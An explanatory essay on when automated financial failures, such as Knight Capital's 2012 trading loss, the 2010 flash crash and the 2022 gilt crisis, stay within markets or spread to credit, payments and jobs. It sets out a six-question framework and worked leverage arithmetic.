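# When automated financial failures spread into the real economy and when they stay contained

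## How trouble in financial markets reaches households and firms

An automated financial failure is a loss or disruption in finance caused or worsened by faulty code, sound programs interacting badly, or people mechanically following fixed rules and models. Some move billions of dollars in minutes with no detectable effect on the real economy. The real economy means production, jobs, wages, household spending and business investment, as distinct from trading in financial claims such as shares and bonds. Other failures end in recession, or would have without a rescue. The size of the loss is a poor guide to whether a failure will harm the real economy. Tracing the loss from one holder to the next is more useful, because it shows whether the loss reaches anything that households and firms depend on.

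Households and firms rely on the financial system for making payments, borrowing, saving, investing and insuring against risks (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2026). Trouble in a financial market harms them when one of these services becomes more expensive, harder to get or unavailable. Borrowing is especially exposed because lenders base many of their rates on market prices. Breeden explained in the Bank of England speech *Risks from leverage* (2022) that the market in UK government bonds, or gilts, underlies around £2 trillion of company bonds and fixed-rate mortgages. When gilt prices fall, the interest rate they offer a new buyer rises, and rates on new mortgages tend to follow. Market losses can also leave banks less able to lend, if the losses are large enough. When the investment firm Archegos failed in 2021, its banks lost around $10 billion, by Breeden's account.

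### One small balance sheet

*With Leverage Comes Responsibility* (2023) is a speech by Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that oversees financial stability. In its example, a fund takes £100 from its investors, borrows another £100 and buys £200 of government bonds. The fund's equity, which absorbs its losses, is what it owns minus what it owes, or £100. Its leverage is its assets divided by its equity, or 2.

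Now bond prices fall by a quarter. The bonds are worth £150 and the debt is still £100, so equity has halved to £50 and leverage has risen to 3, even though the fund has done nothing. According to Hall, the fund can sell bonds to repay debt, raise money from its investors, or accept the higher leverage and wait.

| | Bonds | Debt | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £200 | £100 | £100 | 2 |
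| After a 25% fall in prices, if the fund waits | £150 | £100 | £50 | 3 |
| If it then sells £50 of bonds and repays debt | £100 | £50 | £50 | 2 |
| If its investors put in £25 instead | £150 | £75 | £75 | 2 |

A fund that delays selling some of the bonds backing its loan loses nothing if prices recover. If prices keep falling, the lender or the fund's manager will close the whole position before the bonds are worth less than the loan. Hall calls this jump from a partial sale to a total one a cliff edge.

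When prices fall, a fund that wants to return to its old leverage must sell assets, and the amount rises steeply with leverage. If the fund starts with assets A and leverage L, and prices fall by a fraction x, it must sell A × x × (L − 1). For example, a fund with £100 of equity and leverage of 2 holds £200 of bonds and must sell £20 of them after a 10% fall. At leverage of 4, it holds £400 of bonds and must sell £120, six times as much for twice the leverage.

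The fund may be forced to sell. Suppose its £100 loan is a repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds and arranged as a sale with a promise to buy them back. For safety, the lender advances less than the bonds are worth, say £90 for every £100, so £150 of bonds is ample security for the loan. But lenders grow nervous when markets fall. If this lender decides to advance only £60 per £100, the same bonds support a loan of only £90. The fund must then find £10, perhaps by the next day, even though its bonds have not fallen any further. A demand for more cash or collateral after prices have moved against a borrower is called a margin call. Holders of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) also face margin calls. Selling at whatever price is available to meet a margin call, a leverage limit or withdrawals is called forced selling.

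At this point the fund is solvent, because it owns £50 more than it owes. But it is short of cash, and that can still cause it to fail.

How much damage the fund's sales do depends on liquidity, which is how easily an asset can be bought or sold quickly without its price moving much. In many markets liquidity comes from market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell and earn the gap between their two prices. Like the fund, they use borrowed money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* models how traders can keep a market liquid only while they can get funding, and how the funding they can get depends on the market's liquidity. Under certain conditions, a shortage of either worsens the other. Hall observes that market makers become more cautious when uncertainty rises, so there are fewer buyers just as forced sellers arrive. Suppose the fund has sold its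 £50 of bonds, and sales by it and similar funds push prices down another 10%. Its remaining bonds are worth £90, its equity is £40, and it has to sell £10 more. One small fund's sales would barely affect the market, but hundreds of funds holding the same bonds on the same terms could overwhelm the buyers.

To see how this reaches people who own no bonds, change one label. Let the fund be a bank and the bonds be loans to households and firms. The bank has the same arithmetic and the same wish to get its leverage down, but it cannot easily sell a half-finished factory's overdraft. It can decline to renew it. The £50 reduction is then £50 of credit that a business expected and did not get. Economists call this a fall in credit supply, the amount lenders are willing to lend at given terms, and they separate it from a fall in how much borrowers want. (Real banks run at much higher leverage than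 2, so a much smaller loss is enough.)

### Three kinds of automated failure

Some automated failures start with faulty code. In August 2012, obsolete code on one of eight servers at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders into the market in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

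Automated programs sometimes cause damage in combination even though each works as its designers intended. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a large automated program rapidly sold stock-index futures. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders who dominated the market kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell.

In the remaining kind of automated failure, it is mostly people who act automatically, following a fixed rule or a model's output as if they had no discretion. In the gilt crisis of autumn 2022, funds that managed bonds for UK pension schemes sold those bonds into a falling market to reduce their leverage and meet margin calls. Before the credit collapse of 2008, banks and rating agencies relied on mathematical models of mortgage risk, which the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found had replaced judgment "in too many instances".

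Neither the gilt crisis nor the 2008 crisis was a software fault. Breeden attributed the gilt crisis to "poorly managed leverage". The commission blamed the 2008 crisis on human action and inaction, and expressly ruled out "computer models gone haywire". Its list of causes included models, but also thin capital, careless mortgage lending and debts that firms had to renew every night. The 2008 crisis is still relevant here, with that reservation, because computers can work exactly as specified while the institutions that rely on them all go wrong at once.

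Knowing the kind of failure helps engineers and regulators decide what to repair, but it helps much less in predicting how far the loss will spread. A coding error inside a large payments bank could hurt more people than a bad model at a hedge fund that owes little to anyone.

### Why a fall in AI shares is a different event

Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 18% and the broader S&P 500 fell nearly 12%, as Carbonaro reported in *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (2026). Investors sold mainly because they changed their minds about what AI companies will earn. A fall in AI companies' shares is an automated financial failure only if something automated goes wrong or makes the fall worse.

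An ordinary fall in share prices can still hurt the real economy by making people poorer. The economics blog post Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses an estimate that American households spend about 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $3 trillion loss would therefore cut spending by roughly $81 billion. The post judges that a drag of this size would not by itself turn US growth negative, though a disorderly fall would also add uncertainty, which depresses spending too. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Mitra and Rapach (2026) project that drops of 25, 35 and 50% in the S&P 500 would lead to cuts in household spending that are sizable by historical standards. The effect on spending depends on the loss lasting, so a fall that reverses within minutes is unlikely to change household spending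 much.

An automated failure can overlap with its trigger. In November 2026 the Bank of England judged that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had amplified the swings in AI shares, with limited effects on other markets, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Where leverage limits or margin calls cause the funds to sell, the extra fall in prices is an automated failure in the sense used here, and the rest of the fall is the trigger. The Bank also warned that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead investors to cut their positions in government bonds. That would affect mortgages much more directly.

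### Contained or spread: six questions

A failure has spread when it leaves credit, payments, jobs or output measurably worse than they would have been without it. It is contained when its losses stay with traders and investors and have no measurable effect on any of the four. Large price swings alone do not mean a failure has spread. As Hall noted in his speech, "market instability is not the same as financial instability". A small effect can be lost in the normal variation of economic statistics, so a failure classed as contained may still have done some harm outside markets.

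Six questions, taken in order, sort one outcome from the other.

1. Do prices recover in time? "In time" means before a margin call, a loan renewal or a formal valuation obliges somebody to act on the wrong price. If they do, and no firm has locked in a serious loss by trading in the meantime, the enquiry can stop here.
2. Can the failed firm bear its loss? It may have the equity, or find new owners who will supply it. If it can pay what it owes, or if it closes in good order while rivals take over its customers, and prices have settled, there is no need to go further.
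3. Are others forced to sell? This concerns investors who had no part in the failure but hold the same assets with borrowed money. If nobody has to sell, the loss stays where it fell. That closes the matter unless the holders are themselves lenders, whose losses can reduce credit without a single forced sale.
4. Does credit shrink? If lenders cut back because of the failure, it has spread, and what remains is to judge how far. If they carry on lending on much the same terms, only a breakdown in payments could still carry the harm outside the markets.
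5. Do payments work? Wages, bills and the settlement of trades all run on systems that can stop without any price having moved. For a failure that touches those systems the assessor has to ask this even where an earlier answer would have closed the case.
6. Can anyone stop it? A backstop is an authority or facility able to lend, buy, guarantee or halt trading when private parties will not. A good answer here can prevent most of the harm. It cannot show that there was no danger.

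The questions follow a loss from a price to a firm, then to other investors, lenders and the public. Payments are the exception, because an outage can reach the public directly. Evidence also tends to appear in roughly this order. Prices are visible within minutes and a firm's loss often within a day, while a change in lending may take months to show in the figures. An assessor who began with credit would wait a long time for data that answers to the earlier questions might have made unnecessary. The central bank backstop comes last because anyone who starts by assuming it will be used tends not to look closely at the underlying problem.

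### Three errors

A temporary paper loss becomes a real one when an investor has to sell before prices recover. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* describes the flash crash as "evaporating over one trillion dollars within 30 minutes". That fairly describes prices during the crash, but by the close a fall of nearly 1,000 points in the Dow Jones index had narrowed to 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). If the small fund's bonds drop from £200 to £150 and return to £200 before anyone calls for cash, it has lost nothing. If it sells £50 of them at the bottom to repay debt, the bonds it keeps recover only to about £133. After subtracting its remaining debt of £50, it has £83 of equity, down from £100. The missing £17 has gone to whoever bought the bonds. This loss is permanent, but it is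 a transfer between investors and affects the real economy only if the loser then fails or stops lending.

A successful rescue does not show whether there was real danger. It may have prevented serious harm, or a cautious authority may have acted when it did not need to. In 2022 the Bank of England bought gilts and stopped a spiral of forced sales. According to Breeden, without the purchases there would have been an "excessive and sudden tightening of financing conditions for households and businesses". This is the Bank's judgement of its own decision, and it cannot be tested. The useful evidence dates from before the rescue: whether sales were causing more sales, whether buyers had gone, and whether the sellers had any other source of cash.

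Blaming a market failure for harm caused by its trigger distorts estimates of the total damage more than any other error. The Bank for International Settlements' *Leverage and liquidity backstops* (2022) separates the two in the gilt crisis, finding that a change in the British government's tax and spending plans set off the rise in yields and that forced selling amplified it. In *What caused the LDI crisis?*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) estimate that selling by the pension-linked funds accounted for half of the fall in gilt prices, with fiscal policy likely accounting for the other half. It would therefore be wrong to blame the funds for the whole increase in the mortgage rates households were offered that autumn.

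For 2008, it is harder to separate the damage done by the financial panic from the damage done by falling house prices, and people still dispute the split. The commission described a single chain of events in which the collapse of the housing bubble led to panic, frozen credit and a deep recession. *Financial Crisis Primer* (2010), written by some of its members, treats the panic as distinct from both the housing bubble and the prolonged recession. If that distinction is right, the fall in house prices caused some of the job losses, because it would have cut household spending and building work even if every bank had stayed open.

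## Do prices recover before anyone has to act on them?

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 stayed contained mainly because very few of the contracts that connect share prices to households and firms came due before prices recovered. This was partly luck, because if the same fall had started an hour later, trading would have closed before prices recovered.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

May 6, 2010 was already a bad day for investors because of the European debt crisis. The first official account, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), calls the decline before 2:30 p.m. "significant, but not extraordinary". (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates US futures markets.) Staff of the two agencies published a fuller report that September, and Kirilenko and colleagues quote its main passages.

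At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, which are contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. The staff report does not name the company, but Rooney writes in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* that the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager.

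The company used an algorithm that split the order into small pieces. Each minute, it aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. It had no price limit and no minimum time.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The high-frequency traders did not want to keep their contracts and soon began trading them with one another. According to the staff report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

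By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when the next trades would set off a chain of waiting sell orders and push the price outside a fixed range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning.

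When trading reopened, the price steadied and began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were recovering.

Some individual shares took longer to recover. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed its own trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, so orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had turned upward. Prices like that came from stub quotes, which market makers posted at absurd prices only to satisfy a duty to quote.

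Most securities fell much less. About 86% of them stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to the CFTC and SEC. But between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges cancelled these trades. About 70% of the securities involved were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share.

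### Why selling tied to volume feeds on itself

A rule that sells a fixed share of trading volume relies on heavy trading being a sign of many buyers, which it usually is. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, and the algorithm's own sales added to it.

A simple model shows the loop. Suppose that unrelated trading produces B contracts of volume a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands n times within the minute, counting the first sale. Volume V in minute t is then:

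V(t) = B + 0.09 × n × V(t − 1)

If n is small, volume settles at B ÷ (1 − 0.09n). If n is 12 or more, it never settles, and each minute's sales are larger than the last. Kirilenko and colleagues' figures for the three previous days imply ordinary volume of about 5,900 contracts a minute, which gives these results:

| Times each contract changes hands (n) | Volume per minute settles at | Algorithm's sales per minute |
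|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,500 | 580 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 730 |
| 6 | 12,800 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 5,300 |
| 12 | No limit | Rising every minute |

At the pace in the first row, selling 75,000 contracts would take more than two hours. On 6 May it took about 19 minutes, or about 3,900 contracts a minute on average. According to the staff report, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using human traders and algorithms that took price and time into account.

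The model leaves out the frightened investors who were also trading heavily that afternoon, so it can't be used to measure how much of the acceleration came from the rule. But it does show why the missing price limit mattered, since a limit would have stopped the algorithm from selling once the price fell too far, however high the volume.

### What the fast traders did, and the dispute over the cause

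Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade over four days, with a code for each account. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded all day but held little at any one time, and labelled the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, these 16 accounts did about a third of all trading.

The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the total stayed below 6,000 even with the slower market makers included. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers outweighed long-term buyers by about 30,000 contracts, far more than these intermediaries were prepared to hold. The high-frequency traders bought at first, but shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped further.

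Over a few seconds, high-frequency traders tend to buy when the price is rising and sell when it is falling, whereas traditional market makers do the opposite. They kept to this pattern in the crash, so testing any one of their programs in a calm market would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper that these traders did not trigger the crash but "exacerbated market volatility". In the published version, they describe the pattern without making claims about cause, because prices and holdings influence each other.

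CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, disputed that the large sell order was to blame. It pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the order was running. CME had an interest in the answer, and its comparison is weak because volume counts a contract again each time it is resold. The order was more than 12 times the 6,000 contracts that intermediaries would hold. A better argument for the exchange is that prices rose while the algorithm was selling its last 40,000 contracts, so a large seller could do great damage only when buyers were already scarce.

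Kirilenko and colleagues cite other researchers who emphasise different parts of the day. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the futures and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down, and Easley and co-authors found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash. The staff report drew on an early version of Kirilenko's paper, so the two do not independently confirm each other. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) took the report to mean that there was "no one culprit".

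Another possible cause emerged in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to mislead other traders. The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash his program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market and changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle whether he caused the crash. His program was off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash and found the data consistent with the staff report's explanation.

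The dispute matters less than it seems for judging whether the damage will spread, because all these explanations fit the same quick recovery.

### Which contracts turn a dip into a loss

Companies have as little reason as households to react to a share price that drops and returns within 20 minutes. They plan factories over months or years, and most rarely sell new shares. Lenders who hold shares as collateral commonly value them once a day, at the closing price. The Dow Jones index closed down about 3% on 6 May, so a lender using closing prices saw a bad but not unusual daily loss.

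Some contracts take effect the moment a price appears. The most common is the stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if a share falls to a chosen price. Suppose an investor owns a share worth $40 and sets a stop at $36. When the price reaches $36, the broker's system sells at the best price available, which might be $20 if there are almost no buyers. The price then returns to $40, but the investor no longer owns the share. Each such sale can also push the price down to the next investor's stop, and the CFTC and SEC suspected that such chain reactions explained some of the worst falls.

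In a speech that September, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said the crash had triggered an estimated $2 billion or more of individual investors' stop-loss orders. If those investors sold at an average of 10% below the closing price, she said, they lost over $200 million. The loss mattered to those investors, but it was only about one five-thousandth of the $1 trillion in the headlines.

The exchanges cancelled trades made at more than 60% below the earlier price, which helped some of these sellers but not others. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15.50 got it back, while one who sold at $16.50 had to accept the loss. Cancellation also created a risk for buyers. If someone bought at $15.50 and resold at $35, the exchanges could cancel the purchase but not the sale, and the buyer would then owe a share they did not have.

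Margin calls can do the same kind of damage if a lender makes them during the dip. A client might have $300 of shares and a $200 loan at a broker that requires equity of at least a quarter of the shares' value. If the shares fall 20% to $240, the client has $40 of equity but needs $60. A broker that checks once a day would miss the shortfall if prices recovered before the check. A system that checks continuously might sell the shares within seconds. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a derivatives trade and guarantee it, can also call for extra margin during the day.

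Some contracts depend on the price at one particular moment. Mutual funds calculate the value of their units from closing prices, and many derivatives pay out according to an official opening or closing price. If the market had reached its low at 3:59 p.m., investors leaving a fund that day would have received the crash price, and lenders would have based that evening's margin calls on it, even if prices had recovered just as quickly the next morning.

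### Prices that stayed down in 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Part of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy that was supposed to limit the losses of pension funds and other investors. The investor, or a firm acting for it, sold index futures as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose. Computers calculated how much to trade, though people often placed the orders.

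In a simple version of the rule, a fund that starts with $100 and aims never to fall below $80 holds shares worth three times the gap between its current value and $80. It therefore starts with $60 in shares and $40 in cash. If share prices fall 10%, its shares are worth $54 and the whole fund is worth $94. The gap is now $14, so the rule allows only $42 in shares, and the fund must sell $12. It has no debt and faces no margin call, but it still has to sell when prices fall, as a leveraged fund would.

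The Brady Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the crash, found that portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares on the Monday. That was over 40% of futures volume, excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. As in 2010, arbitrageurs spread the selling pressure from futures to shares.

It is still uncertain how much of the fall rule-based selling explains. In *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), Richard Roll compared 23 national markets. All of them fell that month, most by more than the American market, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. This suggests investors around the world had some shared reason to sell, but it doesn't show how much faster and deeper rule-based selling made the fall on the day.

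In the October 1987 crash, investors had to act before prices recovered. Margin calls rose to about ten times their normal size, according to Federal Reserve economist Mark Carlson's 2007 history of the crash. The Dow took more than a year to regain its level of the Friday before the crash, and it did not pass its 1987 peak until August 1989. Yet the US economy kept growing, and the next recession did not begin until July 1990.

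One reason is that the crash mostly erased gains that were only months old, and the Dow ended 1987 slightly higher than it started. The direct effect on spending was probably small as well. Shares lost roughly $500 billion on the day of the crash. At Econbrowser's recent rate of 2.7 cents of spending per dollar of lost wealth, spending would fall by $13.5 billion, or about 0.3% of the US economy at the time, though Americans in 1987 may have reacted differently. The Federal Reserve also publicly promised to supply cash to the financial system, and banks kept lending to securities firms.

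If prices do not recover, the crash may still be contained, so the assessor has to find out who bears the loss.

### Two faster recoveries

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the price of 10-year US government bonds jumped and then fell back, while their yield dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then recovered. A joint report by five US agencies found no single cause. In a summary of their work for the LSE business blog, Kirilenko and colleagues cite this "Flash Rally" as evidence that the 2010 crash was not a one-off.

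The move in the yield lasted 12 minutes, too short a time for lenders to change their mortgage offers, and it had no visible effect on credit. If the yield had stayed at its low, mortgage borrowers would have benefited.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but made a typing mistake and created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to an algorithm designed to sell in portions over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order, according to the UK regulators that later fined the bank. The main Swedish share index fell by as much as 8% and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

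The mistake cost Citigroup about $48 million, plus £61.6 million in UK fines. A bank of that size can easily absorb such a loss. If a small broker had made the same trades, prices would have recovered just as fast, but the broker might have failed.

The finance professor Gbenga Ibikunle calls small crashes of this sort "a regular occurrence" in *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (International Banker, 2026). *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) refers to a set of 18,520 of them. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) reports that they usually affect one stock at a time, and that nobody had previously measured systematically how often the price recovered. Their frequency suggests that a typical one does little harm to the economy, but it is much weaker evidence about a rare crash that hits a whole market at a bad moment.

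### Looking for lasting harm

A crash can be over in minutes and still make people less willing to invest. The CFTC and SEC wrote that the violent price swings of the 2010 flash crash had "undermined confidence in the markets". For much of the rest of that year, Americans took more money out of US stock mutual funds than they put in, and some commentators blamed the crash.

The withdrawals are poor evidence of the 2010 flash crash's effect. Savers had also pulled out heavily in 2008, and they kept leaving these funds for years after 2010 as they moved into bonds and cheaper index-tracking funds. Europe's debt crisis gave them another reason to be nervous. A withdrawal also doesn't take money directly from a company. The fund sells the company's shares to another investor, and the company is affected only if a lower share price makes it harder to raise money later.

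Several researchers have looked for a slower effect of fast automated trading in general. *The speed premium* (Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues, 2025) studied two upgrades, in 2005 and 2010, that made trading on the Nasdaq exchange faster. It compared the cost of equity, which is the return that shareholders require, for Nasdaq companies and similar companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

After the 2010 upgrade, this cost rose at the Nasdaq companies relative to the others, by 0.14 or 0.27 percentage points a quarter depending on which of two formulas is used. The starting level was about 3.5%. The 2005 upgrade gave a clear result with only one of the formulas. The paper's preferred explanation is that fast traders respond to the same signals at the same time, so shares move together more and become riskier to hold. For the most easily traded shares, the benefit of better liquidity outweighed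 this added risk, and the cost fell.

*The speed premium* (revised October 2026) also reports that, after the upgrade, companies whose shares had moved relatively little with the market invested less, while those with the most liquid shares invested relatively more. A test on the Hong Kong exchange supported the findings on financing costs.

This is the best evidence that automated trading affects the real economy even without a crash, but the study estimates the cost of equity from how closely each share follows the market and from average past returns, rather than observing what companies paid. The 2010 upgrade also took place in April and May, around the time of the flash crash. Comparing exchanges should remove most of the crash's influence, unless the crash frightened Nasdaq investors more than others.

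Researchers have also studied whether automated trading makes share prices more useful to managers deciding what to invest in. *Algorithmic Trading and Investment-to-Price Sensitivity* (Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev, 2022) examined US companies from 1996 to 2019 and found that where algorithms were more active, investment followed share prices more closely and the companies later performed better. An average amount of algorithmic trading made the next year's capital spending respond about 50% more to a change in the share price. In a smaller sample of 120 stocks, strategies that profit purely from being faster had the opposite effect.

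In a Duke University dissertation, Yan (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about algorithmic trading as a whole. Yan found that investment became less sensitive to share prices, and that companies did worse after periods of heavy algorithmic trading. The findings differ so much that even the direction of the overall effect on investment is uncertain. None of these studies shows that the half-hour crash of 2010 reduced employment or output.

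### Checking for a recovery, and being misled

An assessor first needs the price just before the automated failure began. The previous day's close is a misleading baseline for 6 May. Measured from that close, the Dow recovered only about two-thirds of its fall, but much of the remaining loss occurred before the algorithm started. Measured from 2:32 p.m., the E-mini had recovered almost completely by 3:08.

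An index can also recover while individual securities are still falling. At 2:47 on 6 May the futures were rising while Accenture was falling to one cent. A check on whether prices have recovered should therefore cover single shares, exchange-traded funds and related markets. Trading volume at the recovered price matters too, because a few small trades do not show that a large holder could sell there.

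The next step is to check whether prices were still down when clearing houses and brokers calculated margin, when funds set their unit prices, or when any large derivatives expired that day. A ten-minute fall that covers one of those moments may do more damage than a two-hour fall that misses them all. Stop-loss orders and automatic account closures can be triggered at any time, so only brokers' records will show how many the fall set off.

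Early recoveries sometimes fail. On the morning after the 1987 crash, the Dow rose sharply in the first hour but lost the gain by midday. Prices may also recover because an authority steps in to buy, as in the 2022 gilt crisis, and could fall again when the buying stops. Circuit breakers, such as the single-stock trading pauses the SEC approved in June 2010, can stop a price from moving without bringing back buyers.

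After an exchange cancels the most extreme trades, official price records may show a milder crash than the one traders experienced. Some firms will have already made further trades that relied on the cancelled ones, and price charts will not show their losses.

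## Can the failed firm bear its loss, and can others take over its work?

When prices recover quickly, most investors end up where they started, but a firm that traded heavily at the wrong prices is left with a loss. The loss stays contained if the firm's equity covers it, so that everyone the firm owes gets paid, and if its customers can get the same service elsewhere. Knight Capital's equity covered its loss in August 2012, and rivals could have handled most of its business, yet it came within days of closing. In December 2013, HanMag Securities, a small Korean broker, lost more than its equity, and other brokers had to pay.

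### Forty-five minutes at Knight

Knight was a broker and market maker in New Jersey that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. The SEC's order traces the fault to 2003, nine years before the failure, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check that Power Peg still worked.

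In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, flagged orders started Power Peg on the eighth server, and without a working counter it kept trading. Knight's engineers then removed the new code from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those too. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

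Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. These positions nearly offset each other, so a general rise or fall in the market would have cost Knight little. The loss came from Knight's own effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of all the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Its buying pushed prices up, and when they fell back, the shares were worth less than Knight had paid. The return to normal prices protected other investors, but Knight lost more than $460 million.

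### A solvent firm that nearly closed

Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) shows equity of $1,497 million on 30 June, so the loss took about 31% of it. But $433 million of that equity was goodwill and other intangible assets, which a firm cannot use to pay its bills. The loss took 43% of the remaining $1,064 million, so even without the intangible assets, Knight's assets were still worth much more than its debts.

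Even so, the same filing reported "substantial doubt" about whether Knight could stay in business. A market maker depends daily on other firms' trust, because brokers can stop sending it orders and lenders can ask for more collateral. Knight Capital Group (2012) said the loss had led to a collapse in confidence among customers and trading partners, and then to a liquidity crisis. Knight had $365 million of cash at the end of June, less than it lost in those 45 minutes. An analyst quoted in InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers* warned that Knight might also breach the terms of its loans.

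US brokers must also hold a minimum amount of net capital, which counts mainly assets they can quickly turn into cash. Knight's two main American brokers, which merged at the end of June, had reported $292 million between them. On those June figures, the merged broker could not have absorbed the loss without help. Knight said that its brokers met the requirement at all times, while the SEC described "significant net capital problems" in its order. Both statements could be true if the parent company moved cash into the broker.

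### Who paid and who gained

Knight's shareholders bore the loss. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reports that the shares fell 32% on the Wednesday of the error and another 63% on Thursday, to $2.58. Those falls imply an earlier price of a little over $10 and a drop of roughly $750 million in the company's market value. The drop was much larger than the trading loss, probably because investors feared that Knight would close or have to sell new shares cheaply.

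Knight sold new shares cheaply. On 6 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced a $400 million investment from the investment bank Jefferies, the rival trading firm Getco and four others. In return, they received preferred shares convertible into 73% of the company, at about $1.50 per ordinary share.

These investors supplied the cash, but the old shareholders in effect bore both the trading loss and the cost of the rescue. Knight's shares were trading at $3.11 that afternoon, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*. At that price, the new stake would be worth about $830 million. Knight Capital later recorded a $373 million "deemed dividend" to reflect the discount.

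In December 2012 Getco agreed to merge with Knight in a deal worth roughly $1.4 billion, according to FX Markets' *Knight Capital and Getco merger to close in Q2*. That is a little under $4 per share, counting both old and new shares. At that price the rescuers had more than doubled their money in under five months, while anyone who had held Knight shares since July had lost about 60%.

Most of the $460 million Knight lost went to other traders, such as investors who sold it shares at inflated prices. Others who bought the same shares during those minutes also lost money because they paid too much.

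Only a small part of the money Knight Capital Group lost was payment for work. Its *Form 10-K* puts the total cost at $468.1 million, of which $457.6 million was the trading loss. The rest, about 2%, went mostly to lawyers and other professionals. Raising the new money cost another $40.5 million in fees and expenses.

### Whether rivals could do Knight's work

Knight handled 11% of US share trading in the first five months of 2012, according to figures quoted by Popper, and was the largest market maker for small investors' orders. If a firm of that size stops, its rivals must handle about 12% more trading on average (11 ÷ 89), which is well within normal day-to-day variation. UBS, Citibank and Citadel competed with Knight for this business, and Citadel traded about as much as Knight.

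Christopher Nagy, a consultant who had worked for the broker TD Ameritrade, told Popper that large brokers would probably find a replacement for Knight, but that small ones might struggle to find one immediately. He called Knight's links with small brokers "unmatched".

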